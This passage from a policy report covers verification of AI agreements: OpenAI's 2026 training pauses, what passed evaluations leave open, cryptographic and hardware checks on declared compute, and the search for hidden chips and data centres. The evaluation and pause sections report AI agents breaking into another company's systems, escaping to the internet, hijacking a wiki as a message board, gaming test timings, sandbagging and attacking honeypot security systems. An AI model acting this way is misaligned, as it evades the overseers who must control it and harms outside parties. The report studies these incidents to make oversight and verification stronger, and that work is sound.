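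An earlier assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), had better terms. It covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers still cannot see what the companies removed, but they know whether the assessors thought it mattered to the conclusions.

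### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, and again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the "latest models intended for deployment" | Reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models |
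| Length | Two weeks, without exact dates | 11 days, ending 1 October |
| When the public heard | 18 August, after the two weeks | About 25 September, during the pause |
| Stated condition for resuming | None in advance | "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" |
| When OpenAI announced the end | 18 August | 23 October |

Outsiders had no promise to check during the first pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the pause in the past tense and named no outsider who had confirmed it. The stated terms also did not cover runs on models that OpenAI did not intend to deploy. After the two-week pause, the company went on with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

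The second pause came with a promise, but outsiders had trouble establishing even its dates. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing other incidents on 25 September. A later OpenAI statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, implies that the pause began about 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company restarted training on 1 October and announced the restart on 23 October. During those three weeks, someone following the news could reasonably have believed the pause was still in force.

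Power readings would not have helped much to verify that training had stopped, because data centres keep serving customers during a pause and reinforcement learning can produce similar readings. The METR and Redwood researchers were almost certainly at OpenAI during part of the first pause, but they were there to study the monitoring system.

Evidence of a breach would therefore have had to come from inside. The clearest evidence would be a job record showing reinforcement learning on a covered model during the pause, or saved copies of the model from the start and end of the pause with different weights. Inspectors would also have reason to look closer if the records didn't explain what thousands of busy chips were doing, and an engineer who had worked on the run could report it. But a permitted experiment would produce the same kind of job record as a forbidden one, so inspectors would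 need to know exactly which models the pause covered and how large a run had to be to count as a breach.

A developer could also stop updating the weights but keep generating attempts, then train on them once the pause ended. The attempts would be somewhat stale, but the pause would delay the developer less than it appeared to. According to OpenAI, the second pause included internal inference, which would prevent this.

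OpenAI made more checkable commitments in the same August announcement. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. An auditor could compare the time of each alert with the time of the pause. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. That figure varies a lot between workloads, but an auditor who found monitors using 2% would have reason to ask what they were skipping.

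Nothing public suggests that OpenAI broke either pause, and the company says the delays were costly. But the absence of bad news is weak evidence of compliance. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about a group of agents that hijacked the site and used it as a message board.

### What a passed evaluation leaves open

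Suppose an auditor confirms that a developer ran the promised tests on the right model, and the model passed. The developer has met its duty to test, but the model may still be dangerous.

Tests can miss abilities, because a failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed with those tools, in that time, when asked in that way. OpenAI says the trouble with its long-running model arose partly because the model was persistent, which gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. A short test offers fewer such chances. A model may also distort its own score. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reported in 2025 that METR had caught o3 trying to game 1% to 2% of its test cases. In one case, o3 rewrote the computer's timing functions to make its code appear fast. METR was also concerned about *sandbagging*, in which a model hides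 what it can do until after the test.

A model that recognises a test can behave well during it and badly afterwards. OpenAI built *honeypot* tests, which tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did. That is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way in ordinary work, but a model that had learned to spot honeypots would also score zero. OpenAI says the figures describe behaviour under test conditions. Reading Astra's chain of thought might help distinguish these explanations, though Fortune cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect its real motives.

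Even if the model does not recognise the test, a clean result does not rule out rare misbehaviour. By the same arithmetic as for sampling missiles under New START, a model that misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks would pass 300 independent tests about 74% of the time, but would misbehave about a thousand times in a million similar tasks. After 300 clean tests, an evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1%. Records of real use can reveal misbehaviour that a few hundred tests miss. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

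Developers also make ordinary mistakes. On 22 September OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related evaluations, because it had misconfigured the evaluations. An auditor who checked only that OpenAI had run them would have approved the wrong scores.

Logs and a fingerprint of the weights can establish that a developer ran a test on a given model, but someone has to repeat the test to find out whether the developer ran it properly. Research is needed to determine whether the test measures the danger, because the developer's records can't show that. For example, an auditor who carefully confirmed a model's score on a written virology exam might still learn little about whether the model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

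An evaluation is stronger evidence when it finds a dangerous ability than when it doesn't. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack, which showed that it had the ability. A rule that adds safeguards when a model shows a dangerous ability therefore rests on firmer evidence than a rule that removes them when the model doesn't show it. But a rule that adds safeguards also gives the developer a reason not to look very hard for such abilities.

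### A vague promise, rewritten

Under its September promise, OpenAI could resume training once it was "confident" in its additional safeguards. Only OpenAI could judge when that was. A checkable version could use terms like these, with illustrative numbers:

*The company will run no reinforcement learning, and generate no attempts for it, on any model that matches or exceeds GPT-5.6 Sol on a named set of tests. This applies in every data centre it owns or rents. It will announce the start and end of the pause within 48 hours, and give an outside reviewer all job records, chip-use data and saved models from the period. It will resume only after the reviewer has confirmed in writing that:*

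1. *monitoring covers at least 99% of these models' actions, by the reviewer's own count;*
2. *the reviewer has retested every weakness on a dated list and found it closed;*
3. *a team of attackers has spent ten days trying to reach the internet from the training systems without detection, and has failed.*

Had these terms applied in 2026, waiting 22 days after the pause ended to announce it would have been a breach. July's estimated coverage of 75% to 94% would have failed the first condition, and the company's own statement that it had fixed a flaw would not have met the second.

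The new wording also has drawbacks. The 99% figure is a proxy, and the worst behaviour could lie in the remaining 1%. A dated list includes only weaknesses that someone has already found, while a company judging its own confidence can also consider a vague worry that nobody yet knows how to test. The pause would also stop harmless training that happens to use a capable model. A company that pauses voluntarily might announce nothing, to avoid a public finding that it broke its own terms. And if a company met all three conditions while its own engineers still had doubts, the new wording would let it resume training, which the original promise, taken seriously, would not allow.

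## How could declared computing be checked without exposing the model?

A developer could settle most doubts about a declared training run by handing over its code, data and weights, but this would give a rival the model. Baker and colleagues looked for ways to check a run without revealing the model. In their breakdown, known data centres require three checks: that the operator did the declared work, that the results have the required properties, and that the declared jobs account for all the computing.

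Their methods draw on published research and on interviews with 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, machine learning and international relations. They adapted their framework from one the IAEA uses, sketched how each method could work, and then looked for ways to evade it. RAND, the American research institute where most of them work, released the study as a working paper, before formal peer review.

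A cheater has to get past only one check, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. If the checks caught 95% of false declarations and 95% of forbidden models but only 40% of undeclared jobs, a careful cheater would run an undeclared job.

Computer scientists have worked for decades on ways to prove something about private data without revealing the data. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes one party running a program on its own data while the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. For AI, the hard part is providing that certainty when a rival owns the hardware.

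Suppose a company declares the training run from the earlier compute example, which used 10,000 chips for 90 days to train a model with 400 billion parameters, and says it excluded certain biological data. It gives a rival government cryptographic fingerprints, called *hashes*, of its code, its data and its *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training. The hashes don't reveal what the files contain. The company keeps the files, but it can no longer swap them without the government noticing.

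Baker and colleagues describe three technical routes from there, besides others that rely on employees and intelligence services.

| Route | What it records | Who holds the records | What they can show | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the chip | The code, data and model that the chip used | The company keeps signed certificates and shows them to the verifier | This model came from this code and data | The chip's design, manufacture and secret key |
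| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers, or hashes of it | Taps at the site, under joint control | The traffic fits the declared work | The taps, and the absence of any connection around them |
| Analog sensors with re-execution | Power draw, plus the company's checkpoints | Sensors at the site hold the readings; the company holds the checkpoints | Sampled work is genuine, and declared work explains the site's total | The sensors and the cluster that repeats the work |

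### Attestation by the chip

An *attestation* is a statement about what a chip ran, signed with a secret key inside the chip. It depends on *secure boot*, which lets a chip start only with approved basic software. During the company's run, this software would record hashes of the code, the data and the resulting model, and sign them as a certificate. The verifier would check the signature and compare the hashes with those in the declaration.

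The company might withhold a certificate for a job it wanted to hide. To guard against this, each chip could count the certificates it issues on a counter that its owner can't turn back. If the count is 412 and the company produces 411 certificates, the verifier knows one is missing.

The verifier also wants to know whether the model is dangerous. Confidential computing is a hardware feature that lets an agreed program work on encrypted data without revealing the data to the machine's owner. The company would load its model weights, the verifier would load its test questions, and only the test result would come out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

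All of this assumes that the chip reports accurately, although the company's government may have influenced its design and the company has physical access to it. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often can't fix hardware flaws after sale, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

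Scale is another obstacle. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs that use several GPUs at once, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Unless newer chips remove this limit, the method is better suited to testing a small model on one chip than to certifying a run on 10,000.

### Recording the traffic between chips

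Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A *network tap* copies some of that data as it passes. Engineers can add taps to existing data centres, and the verifier doesn't have to trust the AI chips.

A tap close to the chips records the most but is the hardest to install. Connections between chips carry around a terabyte a second, often through proprietary parts that engineers would have to redesign. Connections between servers carry closer to 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to tap, but a tap there would miss any data that stays inside a server. Even at that rate, it would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to store only hashes of the data or a random sample of it.

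The verifier could later repeat some of the work and see whether it produces the same traffic. The verifier would also have to show that the instructions sent to the chips implement the declared program and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. A tap that records encrypted traffic is also of little use unless the company shares the keys.

The company may also suspect that the tap is used to steal its secrets, and the verifier may suspect that the company has tampered with it. They could agree on a simple, open design and take apart a random sample of the devices. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a secure processor beside the AI chips to issue "receipts" for the data they process. The processor would combine many detailed receipts into one that contains only what the verifier needs, such as a statement that the run used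 no data from a forbidden set.

Other designs try to avoid a shared processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a cluster. This would give the verifier raw evidence of what the cluster did, but would not determine whether the work was permitted. A working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), outlines a system designed to be added quickly to existing data centres. The two sides would jointly trust only analog parts that they can inspect, such as an optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre into two copies and runs no software. For everything digital, the system would rely on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring.

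This looks like the most practical answer to mutual suspicion, because it is much easier to persuade two governments to inspect a piece of glass than to trust the same chip. But it shifts much of the burden to the place where the computation is repeated.

### A cluster that both sides trust

A power meter can show that the company's chips were busy, but not which model they trained. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) therefore assumes that the declared work ran and relies on other methods to verify this. One of these is *re-execution*, in which the verifier repeats parts of the declared run and checks whether the results match those declared.

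Repeating the declared computation requires the company's weights and data, so Baker and colleagues propose a *trusted cluster*, a small group of machines that both sides help to secure. The verifier would supply and operate the machines. The company would control the space around them, block outside signals and prevent anyone from leaving with a storage device. Only a short, agreed message, such as "pass" or "fail", could leave the cluster.

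Releasing only pass-or-fail answers protects the weights well. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 800 gigabytes, while a thousand such answers carry only 125 bytes. But 125 bytes is enough for a short sentence, which could describe a valuable training method. The company would therefore want to know what the tests check, but if it knows too much, it can prepare its model to pass them.

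Fixed tests reveal the least about the model, but someone has to foresee every question. Human auditors can follow up on an odd result, but they learn more about the model in the process. Baker and colleagues also consider AI auditors, which could ask follow-up questions and then have their memory wiped, though it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

### Does the total add up?

Re-execution can confirm the work the company declared, but not that the company declared all of its work. *Compute accounting* compares the declared work with how much work the site's chips could have done in the same period.

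One version counts how long chips were busy. The example run used 900,000 chip-days at 40% utilisation. If a skilled team could have reached 50%, the same run would have needed 720,000. The other 180,000 chip-days may have been lost to ordinary inefficiency or used for a hidden run of about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly eight times the draft treaty's limit. A verifier who insists on 50% will accuse honest but inefficient companies, while accepting 40% would leave room for a large breach.

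Another version estimates the number of operations from power:

*power = operations per second × energy per operation + overhead*

The meter measures only total power draw. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* points out that the operator controls things that affect how that total breaks down, such as number formats, clock speeds and what the machine does when idle. If the declared work normally takes 500 watts per chip above overhead, but different settings reduce that to 400, the operator could do a quarter more work without changing the reading.

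*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) makes a stronger case for power readings. For the same number of tokens, training takes three times as much energy as inference. An operator can move that energy use around but can't train the model without it. The argument is sound, but the check works only if the verifier knows how many tokens the chips processed, because inference on three times as many tokens uses about as much energy. Taps could help supply that number, so power readings are probably more useful with taps.

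A third version looks at the pattern of the power draw rather than the total, and most experiments have tested this version. Gargiulo and Kulp, who distinguished training from other work on a single GPU, also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested their detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of disguised training for three of the disguises but less for the fourth, which a real cheat would choose. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also took its measurements from an H200, the same model of GPU, so it remains unknown whether the method works at scale.

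False alarms are a bigger problem for readings taken further away. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tested three methods for classifying power traces on five loads that were not training. Each method labelled at least 97% of the traces from each load as training. Two also missed about half of the traces of *asynchronous training*, in which the chips do not all update the model in step.

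Baker and colleagues conclude that sensors are most useful where a verifier can accept a wide margin of error. If the margin must be narrow, every AI chip might need its own sensor, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

### How much of the run must the verifier repeat?

Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so the company could divide the run into segments, each going from one checkpoint to the next, and the verifier would choose some at random. For each chosen segment, the trusted cluster would load the starting checkpoint, train on the declared data and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

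The arithmetic is the same as for sampling missiles under New START. If 0.5% of the segments are false and the verifier repeats 600, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%. The number of repeats needed depends on how small a false share the verifier wants to catch, and hardly at all on the length of the run. The amount of computing those repeats take depends on how long each segment is.

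| Segments in the 90-day run | Length of each | Share of the run in 600 segments | Time to repeat them on 1,000 trusted chips | Storage for all checkpoints (weights only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 minutes | 6% | 54 days | 8 petabytes |
| 100,000 | 78 seconds | 0.6% | 5.4 days | 80 petabytes |

These times are correct only if the trusted chips are as fast as the company's. Shorter segments take less computing to repeat, but the company must save its model far more often.

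The 95% figure also depends on the verifier choosing the segments after the company has handed over its hashes. Otherwise, the company could prepare those segments in advance. The list must cover the whole run, and repeating a false segment must always expose it. If repetition exposed only 80% of the false segments checked, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 91%.

The weakest assumption is that at least 0.5% of the segments are false, because a forged record might be false in only a few places. If a single segment in 10,000 is false, 600 random repeats have only a 6% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest adding tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights.

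A match shows only that the declared steps lead to the declared result. The company might have invented those steps afterwards to explain a model it made another way. One defence is to make the company start from random weights and train on its data in a random order, both of which the verifier can confirm. This helps because it is hard to build a false history around random choices. But in much reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data as it trains, so nobody can shuffle the data in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data instead, and say that researchers have run only limited tests of these defences.

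### When honest work does not match

Even an honest company's segment may not give exactly the same numbers when it is run twice, because chips round their results and the order of the sums affects the rounding. Imagine a chip that keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 0.8 to 100, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. GPUs often run faster if they add numbers in whatever order they arrive, so the order can change from one run to the next. In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow.

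A verifier could accept small differences. But if the tolerance were tight enough that one honest segment in a thousand failed, an honest company would have a 45% chance of at least one failure over 600 repeats. A looser tolerance would reduce that chance, but it would also make cheating harder to detect.

*DiFR* (2025) shows that tolerances can work well for inference. It compares the tokens a model produced with those that a trusted copy predicts from the same random starting point. In one test, the provider had secretly *quantized* the model, storing its weights as shorter, less exact numbers to save money. Given 300 tokens of output from each model, the method would rate the altered one as more suspicious than the original over 99.9% of the time. A second version, which compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens, and sent 25% to 75% less data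 than earlier methods.

These results are strong, but the tests involved shortcuts and bugs, not a government's effort to deceive. The method also requires a trusted copy of the model, which a rival could hold only inside something like the trusted cluster.

The alternative is to remove the differences. Baker and colleagues think this would be fairly easy for inference, mainly by using whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed them from training. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and they say anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. But the model's main calculations ran several times slower than they would have with standard software.

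A slowdown like that would be hard to accept in a training run that already takes 10,000 chips and three months. The developers also published the model's data and code, so the project shows that exact repetition is possible, but not that a company can offer it while keeping its data and code secret. The method depends on the developers' proprietary software, which a verifier would have to inspect.

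Whichever approach they choose, the two sides need to decide in advance how to handle a mismatch. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends testing the system first to learn what typically causes false alarms. If a mismatch occurred later, the company would disclose more at each stage of an investigation until both sides could tell whether the cause was a technical error or malice. Without such a procedure, a cheat could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or one side could treat every malfunction as a breach.

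### Could it work within a few years?

Two 2025 papers on verification agree more than they appear to. In July, Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Baker and colleagues wrote that the on-chip and off-chip methods "will likely be circumventable" until researchers make substantial progress.

Part of the difference is in which agreements they count. Harack and colleagues include agreements to share knowledge of AI risks or to pool resources for a common project, which states could largely verify today. They expect others, including rules on the computing inside data centres, to need a few years of serious effort first. To verify those rules, they propose putting narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and sending the sensitive checks to a separate data centre that both sides have verified. This closely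 resembles the taps, sensors and trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe.

Harack and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion than Baker and colleagues, although they set themselves a harder problem in several respects. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might cover even that work. Baker and colleagues also assume a state determined to cheat, but consider only computing that occupies thousands of chips for months.

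The better explanation is that the papers address different questions. Harack and colleagues ask whether a workable system could exist after serious investment. Baker and colleagues ask the same question and find a plausible response to every obstacle they identified, but they also ask how far anyone could rely on the parts available now. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, contributed to both papers, which makes a contradiction between them less likely.

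They may still differ over what counts as "speculative". Matching a cluster's traffic to its declared program is an open research problem, as is detecting data designed to fool re-execution. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and says most methods need years of research. But it estimates that one kind of secure processor could be ready for existing chips in under two years.

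Nobody can yet say whether "a few years" is realistic, because the serious effort that estimate assumes has hardly begun. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the specific problems were receiving little or no work, and they counted $4.1 million in grants for secure processors of this kind in 2024. The field has grown since then, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss confidential computing, re-execution, analog sensors and related methods.

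The experiments so far support Baker and colleagues' caution about today's tools. They include taking power readings from single GPUs, testing inference checks against ordinary faults, and exactly repeating a fairly small model's training. None tested taps, sensors and a trusted cluster together at a working data centre against a skilled team trying to evade them.

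## Could undeclared data centres and chips be found?

Even if the taps, sensors and trusted cluster all worked perfectly at every data centre a state had declared, a verifier would know what those chips had done but nothing about a data centre the state had left off its list. As nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq, better checks at declared sites can't close this gap, and they give a cheat more reason to work elsewhere.

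### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA safeguards. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the centre, which the inspectors did not routinely enter, and Iraq was building enrichment plants elsewhere.

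After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. Despite Iraqi obstruction, they uncovered much of the programme within months, with help from a defector. Iraq had been separating uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then given up as inefficient. Foreign intelligence agencies had satellites but missed the scale of this work, partly because few analysts expected anyone to use such an old method. A search for hidden AI sites could fail in the same way if analysts looked only for buildings like those American companies build.

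The IAEA's agreement with Iraq covered all nuclear material in the country, so the agency was already entitled to ask whether Iraq's declaration was complete, but it lacked the information and access to find out. Under the Additional Protocol, states must also report related activities, such as uranium mining, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for tiny particles of enriched uranium.

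An AI treaty could copy the wider reporting, for example by making states declare chip factories and orders for large cooling systems. But inspectors would have no equivalent of the cloth, because an empty computer hall holds no trace of the models trained there.

### Evaluating a whole country

The IAEA now judges whether a state's declarations are complete by evaluating its nuclear programme as a whole. Its analysts compare what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and any other information, including public sources and tips from other governments (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). An AI agency could do the same. If a company reported 40,000 chips at a site but shipping records showed 60,000 arriving, the agency would ask about the difference.

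Krawec assessed how feasible AI versions of 24 IAEA tools would be. Krawec rated a shared database of public information highly feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's database collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social-media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Krawec rated voluntary reporting by developers moderately feasible. Mandatory hardware inventories received a low rating because no international body has the power to demand them.

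These ratings reflect how easy each tool would be to set up, not how much hidden work it would find. A covert project would try to stay out of public sources, so the most feasible tool may be one of the weakest against a determined cheat. Inventories are harder to get but more useful, because they give the verifier a total to compare with other records.

### Fifty thousand missing chips

A ledger for a country's chips would resemble the balance that nuclear inspectors keep:

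*chips unaccounted for = chips made + imports − exports − chips confirmed as scrapped − chips found at declared sites*

Inspectors can count chips one by one, so a chip ledger would avoid the measurement errors that occur at a plutonium plant, but it would still contain clerical errors. A distributor might mistype serial numbers, a repair shop might throw away broken parts without recording it, or a bankrupt company's servers might change hands without paperwork.

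Suppose a country should have 5 million chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. That sounds thorough, but it leaves 50,000 chips. At the effective rate used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they could perform this much computing in 90 days:

*50,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP*

This is 16 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 160 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The chips would pass the treaty's limit in 14 hours. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the 50,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts (MW). These figures assume that the gap consists of real chips rather than typing errors, and that one owner has them all and can connect them.

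A gap of this size has already appeared at one company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a report that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. American authorities are investigating the company over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Epoch AI's estimate includes the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

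### What satellites can see

A 70 MW site is hard to make small, which helps a satellite search. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, looked at how the outward signs of a data centre fade as it shrinks. The most useful sign is cooling equipment:

- A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small is odd.
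- A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container, with the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. This limit comes from a single image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Searching a country is also harder than classifying a set of images. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary buildings, a search of a million such buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

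The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is more cautious. Its paper *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to discovering data centres but work better once someone knows where to look. In April 2025, for example, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but images from earlier that month showed that parts of the foundations were still missing.

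Thermal images might also help, because a busy data centre gives off heat day and night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature barely changes over a day, though a factory with a night shift could look similar. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution. FAS has only proposed studying data centres with such images, so it remains unclear how well they would reveal a hidden site.

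The 50,000 missing chips would probably be visible if their owner put them in an ordinary data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if the owner disguised the site, nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

### Electricity

A steady load of 70 MW would stand out in a utility's records, but an analyst could easily mistake the hidden cluster for a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 such mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Metal smelters and other plants that run around the clock also draw steady power.

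Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence, because it is less sensitive. Such data is most useful when the utility is independent of whoever is hiding the chips. If the state is cheating, it may control the utility too.

A site can generate its own power, but generators are visible from above. xAI had sought permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. Aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025. Local people already knew about Colossus, so the photographs revealed extra turbines but did not uncover a hidden site.

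Smaller sites are much harder to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors who made 500 visits a year could cover every site above 10 MW in less than three years, but would need 20 to 60 years to cover every site above 0.1 MW.

### Sales records and smuggling

Sales records can reveal that chips are missing, even if no camera has recorded them. This is easier because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* attributes over 70% of the world's AI computing power to five American companies. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a named owner. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, which count a faster chip as several H100s. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes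 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's map of large data centres concentrates on the biggest sites and covers only about 15% of the total, so a verifier with access to company records could cover much more.

A seller's records also don't show where a chip goes after the buyer passes it on. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives smugglers a reason to hide the final buyer. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* said that smugglers usually import the chips legally into a third country through a shell company or distributor, then relabel them and ship them to China. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred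 thousand chips reached China this way in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One starts from alleged diversions in indictments and news reports, adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, and gives a median of 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each might sell, and gives a median of 700,000. The similar results are reassuring, though the two methods rely partly on the same news reports.

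The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be about 375,000 if that were 80% of all smuggling, and 3 million if it were 10%, before any allowance for false allegations. Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25% for that share, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

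The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so the ledger's 1% gap may be too low. But these smugglers were hiding chips from the United States, not necessarily from the Chinese government. Under an agreement between the two governments, China could find many of the smuggled chips and declare them. The evidence shows that sellers lose track of chips, but it doesn't show that a secret project has them.

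Buyers leave records too. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched over 100,000 public procurement documents for restricted chips and the servers that hold them. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) includes a contract for four Nvidia A100s at a Chinese state research institute. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) traces a network of 374 companies through more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records. A procurement notice can have an innocent explanation, since the supplier may hold stock from before the restrictions or may never deliver. This method is good at exposing routine purchases but is less likely to find a secret project, which probably wouldn't advertise for bids.

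### Asking a chip where it is

The secret key that a chip uses to sign attestations can also help locate it. In one kind of location check, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. The check fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to reply from somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent this.

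American policy is moving towards such checks. The Chip Security Act would require a way to establish where exported chips are, through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the bill received the last approval it needed for inclusion in the annual defence bill in early December 2026, but Congress had not yet passed it. Nvidia has said it will make some overseas cloud companies use its tracking tool, which covers more than 100,000 processors, a small fraction of the chips in use (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

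A chip that stops responding is a useful lead, but it may be broken, switched off, or cut off from the internet for security. A chip in the right place may also be used remotely by someone far away. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips. Exporters will need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Enforcing this depends on data centre operators knowing who their customers are, which a location check cannot establish.

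### People who know

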